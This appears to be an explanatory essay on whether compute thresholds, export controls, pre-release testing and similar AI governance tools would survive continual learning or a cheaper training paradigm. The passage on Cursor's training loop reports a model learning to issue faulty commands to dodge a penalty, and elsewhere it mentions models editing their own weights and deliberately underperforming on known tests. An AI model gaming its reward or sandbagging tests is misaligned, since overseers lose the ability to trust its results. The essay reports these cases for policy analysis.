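# How far AI governance tools depend on today's language models, and what a change of paradigm would do to them

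## How language models are built and released, and which rules depend on it

AI governance is the set of laws, government controls and company commitments meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The part that deals with the most advanced systems grew up around one technology, the large language model. This is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in much the same way, and lawmakers drafted their rules with that method in mind. Some researchers expect the method to change. Whether each rule would still work after that depends on which features of the current method it needs.

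### From training run to release

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It does this through multiplication and addition, using billions of stored numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and nearly everything the finished model can do comes from adjusting them.

Pre-training does most of the adjusting. The developer feeds the model a passage, has it guess each next token, measures how wrong the guess was, and calculates for every weight which direction of change would have improved it. An algorithm then moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and the next passage follows. The loop runs over trillions of tokens. Each multiplication or addition in it is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model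 is its training compute. A rule of thumb gives the size:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's guess at the next token, and about four more work out the corrections to the weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's extra duties for the largest models begin. A single data-centre chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about a week at full speed, but real training runs operate well below full speed and so take longer.

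Running a trained model to get answers, called inference, takes far less computation than training it. Inference skips the corrections made to the weights during training and uses about two operations per weight per token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much computation as about thirty billion such answers. This large block of computation happens in one place, before any customer uses the model, which is convenient for regulators.

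Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a product through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For coding models, the tasks usually come from simulations of a programmer's computer. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

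Throughout this process, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can develop the model further from that point. Cursor, which sells software for programmers, built its model Composer 2.5 on a checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot had released openly, so Cursor did not have to repeat Moonshot's pre-training.

The developer eventually picks a checkpoint and stops changing it, which engineers call freezing the weights. Testing before release concentrates on this frozen copy. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) describes evaluators who also test variants without the safety training, or with further training of the kind a determined user might add. The tests range from single exam-style questions, through long conversations and tasks that the model carries out as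 an agent, to red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Everyone involved then treats the results as a description of the product.

Developers release models in one of two ways. They keep most of the strongest models on their own servers, and customers use them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions and receive answers. The provider sees the traffic and can filter it or cut a customer off. The other way is to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't then recall the weights or watch what people do with them, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

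Developers improve language models in steps. They train further from an old checkpoint or start from scratch, test the result, and release it as a new version under a new name. The weights don't change between versions, so two people who ask the same question a month apart get answers from the same weights.

### What each policy tool rests on

The main tools of AI governance apply at different points in this cycle, some before or during training and others at release or afterwards. Each relies on one assumption about the cycle.

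| Tool | What it does | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Place extra legal duties on models above a set number of training FLOP | Training compute tracks how capable, and so how dangerous, a model is |
| Chip export controls | Restrict the sale of advanced chips to rival countries | Building a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release | The system in use behaves like the checkpoint that evaluators tested |
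| Modification triggers | Require a fresh assessment after a substantial modification, a change large enough in law to make a system count as new | Changes come as separate events that someone can notice and date |
| API access control and cloud know-your-customer rules (KYC) | Let providers monitor and refuse users, and make cloud companies verify who rents their computers | Capable models run on servers that an identifiable company controls |
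| Weight security | Protects the weights against theft | What makes a model valuable and dangerous sits in one set of weights |

Matching each tool to one assumption is a simplification. Export controls, for instance, also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. But the assumptions are separate, so a change in technology could break one and leave the others intact. If training compute stopped predicting danger but developers still needed thousands of chips, compute thresholds would lose their purpose while export controls would keep most of theirs.

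These assumptions don't hold everywhere today. API access controls don't cover open-weight models, and evaluations done before release miss the good deal of learning that already happens afterwards.

### How much models learn after release

Continual learning is learning that continues after release, so that a system's later behaviour depends on its experience in use. The term covers very different mechanisms, which Pacchiardi and colleagues sort by where the experience ends up. They describe a system's answer to a question *x* as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state, made up of its weights and anything else it keeps from earlier exchanges. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so every user gets the same distribution for the same question at any date. Each of their three levels of continual learning is a different way for *z* to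 change.

At the first level, the experience lasts only for the session. The conversation accumulates in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, so later answers depend on earlier ones. Researchers call this in-context learning, and every chat product has it.

The second level adds an external store, where the system saves notes, files or records and reads them back in later sessions while the weights stay fixed. Chatbots with memory work this way, as do agents that keep files of instructions for themselves. This level is also in wide commercial use, and companies are still working on it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), from November, describes how Claude keeps knowledge between sessions. Between tasks, Claude goes back over its records to correct mistakes and organise its notes, a process that developers call dreaming, which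 does not change the model itself. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the same work, Anthropic excludes changes to the weights from its definition of agent memory.

The system's own parameters, which for a language model are mostly its weights, change in response to use only at the third level. Pacchiardi and colleagues class this as a matter for research. They don't count a user deliberately training a model again or a provider issuing a new version, because the system isn't continuously adapting by itself in either case.

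*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well any of this works. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of related problems with a shared hidden structure, and a system can do well only by discovering that structure. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names and whose prices appear in cents in one place and dollars in another. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, which makes part of what the agent has learned false.

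A strong model may score well here without learning anything, so the researchers ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They then computed a normalised gain:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

A gain of 0% means that experience did not improve the score, and 100% means that it closed the whole gap to a perfect score. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window and no added learning mechanism, reached 25.4%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain history, at $18.40 a run, but only 8.6% with a memory system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, at $62.80 a run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simple in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems.

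That is a little too strong as a general statement. Another memory product, Mem0, matched plain history on gain with GPT-5.4 (20.2%) and trailed it only on the raw score, and the margins of error on both figures are wide. It matters more for policy that even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement, and hardly improved with experience on three of the six tasks. Agents tended to form a wrong belief early and keep it. However, the sequences ran to tens of problems, much less than months of office work, and the models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier. The researchers also tested no method that changes weights.

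### Changing the weights

Putting experience into the weights is hard because training on new material overwrites some of what earlier training put there, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A chatbot that trained itself on each day's conversations could get worse at things nobody discussed that day. It also isn't obvious what the system should learn from a conversation, since most users never say whether an answer was good.

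Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni from 27 October 2026, proposes a way to keep models from forgetting old knowledge when they learn something new. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it works. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. It then stops taking input and goes through two stages. In the first, it activates spare parameters, moves the new information into them so that it doesn't overwrite old knowledge, and clears the short-term components for reuse. In the second, it generates practice material by mixing knowledge from different fields, filters it, and trains on the rest. When the researchers taught a model one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, while ordinary further training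 made the model forget them. The maths experiments used a small open model with 8 billion weights. Google hasn't announced a product that uses the method, and people still set the training rules.

In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights could improve its accuracy on maths problems by editing those weights. The model had access to its weights, its own graded answers and a programming environment that blocked all ordinary training. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. One of its tools was the formula W − αuuᵀW, which reduces by a fraction α whatever a block of weights W contributes along one direction u of the model's internal state. The model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems.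 The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics chip.

The experiment is narrower than Fan and colleagues' description of it as a step toward systems that keep upgrading themselves for life. Much of the trouble it addressed was answers that ran on until they hit the length limit; in one case the unedited model repeated a sentence 549 times. Fixing that fault is different from learning a customer's business. The results also depended on model size. In the same family, the model with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they ruined its answers, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that each session began again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated. The newspaper found no independent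 replication as of 26 November.

Two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do something similar to another model. Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a standard maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez cautions in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra probably owed the skill to earlier experiments by people, which it had encountered in training. Both studies started with a model whose pre-training somebody had already paid for, so they don't show whether a frontier model could be built cheaply from scratch.

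Among commercial products, Cursor's coding model comes closest to having its weights changed by use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that starts with billions of tokens of real exchanges between programmers and the model. Software turns users' reactions, such as whether they keep a suggested edit in the code, into a reward signal. The company computes new weights from that signal, runs the updated model through its test suites, and puts it into service if nothing important has got worse. One round takes about five hours. The gains in comparisons on live users were modest. Edits by the retrained model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

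The loop also produced unintended behaviour. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which the model issued a faulty command. The model learned to issue faulty commands when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. The engineers noticed and changed the rule.

This is probably not continual learning at the third level as Pacchiardi and colleagues define it, since engineers run the loop and each round ends in a new version from the provider. For users the difference is small, because the model may change between morning and afternoon. But each version is still a frozen checkpoint that went through tests, and everybody gets the same one.

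A start-up named Trajectory sells a related service for other people's models. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers take an open model, connect it to their own applications, and let the platform retrain it automatically on feedback from work. Each customer's model therefore develops differently. The legal software company Harvey uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. The founders say that people keep control of the training.

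None of these is a general-purpose model that updates its own weights from use, and no laboratory appears to have released one as of the end of November 2026. Google researchers wrote in late October that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. A provider could run such a system without telling anyone, and an outside user would have trouble noticing.

### Who expects a change

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the field took a wrong turn when it made learning separate from use. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed describe their plans for their company, Oak Lab. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate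 and must be continually corrected. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting can be cured. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain and a small fraction of what one data-centre chip draws, but nothing it has shown so far comes close to that.

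Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not turn out to be a barrier, because more of the current kind of training, together with longer context windows, could provide most of the same benefit. Anthropic's investment in memory outside the weights fits that view. The results of Continual Learning Bench also fit it to some extent, since plain context ranked first, but Sutton's side can reply that it scored only 25.4%.

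We can test the policy tools without settling the disagreement by asking what would happen to each tool if the technology changed. Three cases cover the main possibilities.

In the first case, cheap training, a new method reaches frontier capability with a small fraction of today's training compute. If that fraction were a thousandth, the model in the earlier example would need 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a hundred chips at full speed could finish in under a day. Nothing after training changes, so the developer still freezes the weights, tests them and releases them.

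The second case is hosted learning, in which a system run by its provider keeps changing its own weights from use. The original training may be as expensive as ever. The provider still holds the weights, sees the traffic, and can save checkpoints and return to an earlier one, but the product is no longer a single checkpoint. The provider might update one shared model from everyone's use or maintain a separate, changing version for each customer. Cursor's loop comes close to the shared kind, though people and tests still check each new version before it replaces the last.

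The third is local learning. Copies on users' own hardware keep changing their weights, each in its own way, and no company sees the changes or can reverse them. This would require an open-weight model strong enough to matter, a method of updating that doesn't wreck the model, and hardware that ordinary users can afford. The single-chip experiment by Fan and colleagues is encouraging about the hardware but less so about the method, since only the largest of the four models they let edit themselves came out better.

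## The case that these rules will fail if AI is built differently

People who expect today's rules to fail under a new kind of AI give three reasons. The first is that training compute is already a poor guide to danger and is getting worse. The second is that tests and legal duties attach to a finished product, and a system that learns in use is never finished. The third and most drastic is that someone may discover a method that needs far less compute, which would leave regulators with little to monitor. Each reason has its own premise, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

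### When training compute stops tracking danger

The reasoning behind compute thresholds is that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that neither step is reliable enough to support a number written into law. She calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and criticizes the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a 2023 White House executive order. Hooker then headed the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models, and Cohere made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

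Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that caught up with large ones. Over two years, the best scores of models with 13 billion weights or fewer on a public leaderboard rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion. Hooker credits cleaner data and better techniques, such as distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's answers. Developers can also improve results by using more computation when the model answers, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. However, the leaderboard comparisons probably overstate how badly compute predicts performance, because they measure size by number of weights, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much training compute as a large one.

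Hooker's point about architecture, the basic design of the network, bears more directly on a change of paradigm. Convolutional networks for images and transformers for language each changed how much performance a given amount of compute could produce, and Hooker doubts that any forecast based on earlier designs would have remained accurate. She expects another such change. Today's networks are trained on every example about equally often, so they need enormous amounts of compute to learn rare facts. They also tend to lose what they learned earlier when trained on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A design without these faults could make any existing compute threshold irrelevant.

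Regulators could cope with a changing relation between compute and risk if they could predict it, but Hooker thinks nobody can predict it well enough. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict how well a model will guess the next token, but they are much less reliable for predicting when it will acquire a particular ability. Code-writing has improved fairly smoothly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold, yet Hooker did not consider models of its kind decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

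A fixed compute threshold can also fail by catching too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Thresholds may also make themselves less effective over time by giving developers another reason to use less compute, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*.

Hooker would keep thresholds but have them adjust automatically, by ranking models each year on an index of several risk measures and giving the top 5 to 10% extra scrutiny. This would handle gradual change well. Cheap training would be harder to handle, because the ranking depends on annual reports, and regulators might not know who all the developers were if a hundred chips were enough to build a frontier model.

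Hooker's argument would defeat compute thresholds altogether only if dangerous abilities appeared in low-compute models about as early as in high-compute ones. A model that matches last year's best with a tenth of the compute is only a reason to adjust the threshold, but no threshold would work well if a model matched this year's best with a thousandth. The low-compute training example in the previous section used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/1,600 of the EU's figure, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a great many harmless models. Hooker's 2024 evidence is mostly about small models catching up later, which is weaker evidence against thresholds.

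Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as one tool among many, useful mainly for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The most direct reply is Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024. It concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably show up there first. It adds that without thresholds, every new model would need expensive tests, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

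That reply is sound but incomplete. Transformer sets aside what to do once cheaper models acquire the same dangerous abilities, which is a large part of Hooker's worry, and the reply assumes that the best models will remain the expensive ones. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports compute governance, accepts that the approach's promise depends largely on "empirical factors that could change".

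### Products that change after the audit

If compute is used only to select which models to test, the rules depend on the tests. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, asks how useful a test is when the model changes afterwards. His article, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, was published in December 2025 on Lawfare, a site about law and national security.

He distinguishes two ways that use could change a model. It could give the model a new capacity, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. It could also change the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do with the abilities it already has, for example by bringing back a bias its developer had removed. Suppose an audit finds that a new model is no help in building a biological weapon. A pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory then uses it for its own research, and the model gradually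 learns the missing knowledge without anyone intending it. Or a user permanently weakens the safeguards that the audit relied on. In either case, the audit still accurately describes the released version, but that version is no longer the one in use.

Compute thresholds also measure a model before its users have added anything. If every user's copy develops separately, there will be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could make regulation aimed at models unworkable and would also strain entity-based regulation, because important changes would happen outside the company.

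He illustrates the effect on liability with the example of an insurance agent. A developer builds a general model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains it for the insurance industry. Over long use, an agent unintentionally changes the specialised version until it illegally discriminates against clients. The agent caused the change but is least able to notice or prevent it. The developer understands the risk best but released a model that didn't discriminate. The software company knows the industry's rules.

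Laboratories are the obvious choice for legal duties today because they both understand frontier models and control what the models can do. Continual learning would make the choice harder, because users would gain some of that control while the expertise stayed with the laboratories, and most users can't run tests on a model at all.

How much control the provider loses depends on where the changing copies run, which Wilf-Townsend leaves open. If the provider hosts them, it could still find and undo harmful changes, but it would have to constantly monitor what customers do, which he expects to raise real privacy concerns. Only the user could find and undo such changes if the copies ran locally. His point about audits therefore applies in both cases, but expertise and control are separated much more sharply when learning is local.

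All of this holds only if using a model changes what it can do or tends to do, not just what it remembers about its user. Wilf-Townsend calls his predictions speculative and allows that continual learning may amount to better memory, may turn out benign or "may never happen". To check whether use changes abilities, researchers could take a system that fails a test of some dangerous ability and let people use it for months of ordinary work. They would then retest it alongside a frozen copy that has the same notes and records. If the learning system passed and the frozen copy failed, he would be right that use can change what a model can do.

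No such system is on the market, so even the closest evidence is weak. On propensities, Cursor's model learned to issue faulty commands, which lends his argument a little support, but the company ran the learning loop and could correct it. On capacities, Continual Learning Bench found only modest gains, and it did not test any system that changes its weights.

One answer to Wilf-Townsend is that regulators already face part of this problem, because people can deliberately retrain open-weight models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and some evaluators allow for it in their tests. Continual learning would also change models in ways nobody chose. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they modify a model on purpose to break the law, but the insurance agent's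 case is hard because she did not do that.

### A discovery that regulators might not see

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and studies how brains learn, holds the most radical version of the position. He set it out in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*, the first of two long posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap from an unimpressive system to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better and faster than people in nearly every field. Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a method closer to the brain's will. The second post argues that such a system would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die.

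Byrnes argues mainly from the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units built on roughly the same plan, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out blank. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain design, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rocket ships. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and has yet to be found.

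He also thinks it would take little compute to run and train. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousand times less compute than language models took in 2022. His reference is GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts his estimate at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU's threshold. He doesn't defend the estimate in the post, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which would still be nearly impossible to track.

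Byrnes also argues that a change of paradigm would come with little warning. Language models gain powerful abilities early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. He therefore expects the new method to look unimportant until almost the end. He guesses that getting from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a forecast that assumes language models keep improving, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

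If he is right, most of the tools in the previous section's table would have nothing to act on. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system, so knowing where the giant data centres are would help only a little. Before such a system can be trained, the work consists of researchers testing toy models and publishing the results, and he considers regulation of this research too unlikely to be worth discussing. Rules that apply at release might never take effect, because developers who need few chips have little reason to rush out a product to pay for them. Testing would also be less reliable, since a system that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later.

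Byrnes is more tentative about some of this than the scenario suggests. He puts the new method "probably 5 to 25 years" away and adds that nobody knows. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, and that he could be wrong about language models. He also sees slight value in some policies, such as a public assurance from governments that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* concluded more bluntly that AI governance would fail completely, so researchers would have to make such systems safe before anyone invents them.

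The argument holds only if language models fall short, the new algorithm needs little computing power from the start, and useful versions arrive only shortly before overwhelmingly powerful ones. It is hard to test, because Byrnes predicts nothing impressive until late, so the present lack of signs is weak evidence either way. He did say that language models would never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and a language model that did so would refute that claim. A new method that learned a wide range of unfamiliar skills on a handful of chips would support his argument.

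Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied beneath the post. He argues that a poor version of any new method comes before a good one, and that developers make up for its weaknesses with huge amounts of compute. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also expects developers to combine early versions with language models or train them on human text, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes answers that imitating human text would get in the way, just as a reflex to repeat a baffling remark would hinder a person trying to understand it.

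Another commenter argues that evolution builds step by step and keeps only useful steps, so the brain's algorithm may combine something like twenty separate innovations. Researchers would then find them one at a time and have a somewhat better system after each. Byrnes replies that partial versions wouldn't beat what language models already do, so few people would notice until nearly everything was in place. Others doubt that the cortex holds any undiscovered secret. Several proposed replacements for the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, and one critic takes this as a sign that most gains come from scale.

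One commenter estimated a roughly 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group built powerful AI. That scenario is narrower than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. The commenter also estimated a roughly 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thought that people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

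For regulators, the dispute between Greenblatt and Byrnes is mostly about whether a method that ends up needing little compute would need a lot at first. If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous version would need a large cluster, so governments could detect it through compute rules and would have perhaps a year before the method needed far less. If Byrnes is right, they would get no such warning. In either case, experiments on the scale of a brain are already affordable. A comment beneath the post estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost around $30,000 five years later. That amount of compute is about one-thirtieth of the EU's threshold.

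## The case that compute-based and model-based rules can be kept and updated

Defenders of the current rules mostly accept that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but they argue that a compute threshold only needs to help regulators choose which models to examine. They think it can still work if training becomes much cheaper, since the developers with the most hardware should still be the first to reach new abilities. These defenders are a small group. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, co-wrote all four of the works that this case mainly rests on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

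### Deciding which models to examine

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Each step holds only loosely, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. They conclude that passing a compute threshold should mostly trigger duties that impose little burden and are easy to lift, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

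Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the European Commission and test the model, but it may argue that the model doesn't pose the large-scale risks the rules are meant for. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities are equivalent. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment.

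This answers part of Hooker's objection. If a filter catches a harmless model, the model's developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and can ask to be released from the rules. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, and the Commission can designate a missed model only if it knows the model exists.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives several reasons for regulators to use training compute to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities, rather than testing every model. Testing is expensive, has no standard method, and can't begin until the model exists. It is also much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, early enough to protect the weights from theft during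 training. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, so outsiders could check the figure without learning how the model works.

For now, that check is mostly hypothetical. The industry has no standard way to count training compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact amount.

A threshold also needs a way to change. Lawmakers can set a fixed number and let a regulator amend it, as the EU did, or set a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious which way the number should move. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, because a given ability now takes less compute. But a lower threshold would also cover start-ups and universities that can't easily afford to comply, and regulators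 would have to supervise them all.

### What makes hardware easier to govern than software

The second part of the defence explains why regulators should start with compute at all. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry and colleagues compare it with the other things that go into a model, and with the finished model itself. These are their ratings:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
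|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because the biggest clusters contain tens of thousands of chips, fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as a town. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Nobody can do that with an idea once it is public, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because people can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. A few firms also control the supply. According to Sastry and colleagues, as of early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips,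 and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

The last column matters for rules that apply to models. A trained model is a file that regulators can't see from outside or easily measure, so they usually have to find it through the hardware that produced it. But regulators who know where a data centre is still don't know what runs inside it. To learn that, they would need its owner to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy concerns.

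None of the four properties depends on language models. A different kind of AI would still need chips, and Sastry and colleagues expect that even neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons, would probably rely on the same silicon supply chain in the short term. But the properties do depend on scale. Data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so governments can control them without restricting ordinary computers. If ten chips were enough to train a dangerous system, as Byrnes expects, regulators could still count them in principle but would have little chance of finding them.

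### Who reaches a new ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who benefits when training gets cheaper. They describe a model's performance *p* as the result of the money *i* that its developer spends on training compute:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The inner function, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, *f*ₐ, converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. An improvement in either function has two effects. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Through the performance effect, the same spending buys a better model.

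The access effect has been large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard dataset cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the biggest spenders also benefit, through the performance effect.

Suppose that a large company can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a medium-sized company 10²⁵ and a university laboratory 10²⁴. With the current method, a dangerous ability X takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a worse one, Y, takes 3 × 10²⁸, so nobody has either. Three successive improvements to the method then each make every operation ten times as productive, and all three developers can use each one immediately. The last three columns show how much compute the original method would need to match each developer's run, and which abilities the run produces.

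| Total gain | FLOP needed for X | Large company | Medium-sized company | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ (X) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ (X) | 10²⁷ (X) | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²³ | 10²⁹ (X and Y) | 10²⁸ (X) | 10²⁷ (X) |

The access effect eventually lets the laboratory reach X, but by then the performance effect has taken the large company to Y. A regulator who watched only the large company would have seen both abilities there first, and could have used the time before the laboratory reached X to prepare for its spread.

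The amount of time depends on how quickly methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute every nine months. At that rate a tenfold gain takes about 30 months, so the laboratory would get X about five years after the large company. But if a single discovery brought the whole thousandfold gain, and its inventors published it, all three could train a model with X straight away. The large company would still lead, since only it could reach Y, but nobody would have had any warning about X. Pilz and colleagues' model gives the order in which developers reach an ability, but little information about the time between them.

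The biggest developers have widened their lead by raising their spending faster than everyone else and increasingly keeping their best methods secret. That lead disappears at once if a model's weights are published or stolen. It also shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute has improved them little since then and smaller developers have caught up.

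Even a lasting lead protects people only if stronger models can defend against weaker ones. In cybersecurity, a company could use its better model to find and fix software flaws before attackers do, but in biology, a better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to create. Pilz and colleagues therefore claim only that overseeing the largest spenders would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

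### Why a new method might still need large data centres

All of this assumes that having more compute remains an advantage. There are three reasons to think it would, even with a very different kind of AI.

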